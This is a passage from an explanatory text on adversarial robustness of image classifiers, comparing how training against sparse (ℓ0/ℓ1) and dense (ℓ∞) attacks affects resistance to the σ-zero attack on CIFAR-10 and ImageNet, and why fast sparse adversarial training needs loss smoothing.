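These figures date from 2019, and newer attacks such as σ-zero would probably lower them. In more recent CIFAR-10 tests by Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero had to change about two to three times as many values in two networks trained on ℓ1 attacks as in another adversarially trained network. This suggests that ℓ1 training helps against attacks that change only a few values, although the networks also differed in other ways.

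On ImageNet, σ-zero needed slightly fewer changes to fool a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks than to fool an ordinary one. This gives no evidence that training on dense attacks protects against sparse attacks on large pictures. It doesn't prove that the training did harm either, because adversarially trained networks usually misclassify more pictures before any attack, and those pictures count as needing zero changes.

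Training on ℓ0 attacks is also slow, because searching for the right pixels takes many steps. One-step attacks can speed up adversarial training, but the 2025 paper *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* argues that this requires a smoother training objective when the attacks are sparse. One reason is probably that a small adjustment to the network can change which pixels are most vulnerable. The next attack then changes different pixels, and training on it may pull the network in a different direction. Training on dense attacks largely avoids this problem because the attacker changes every pixel each time.
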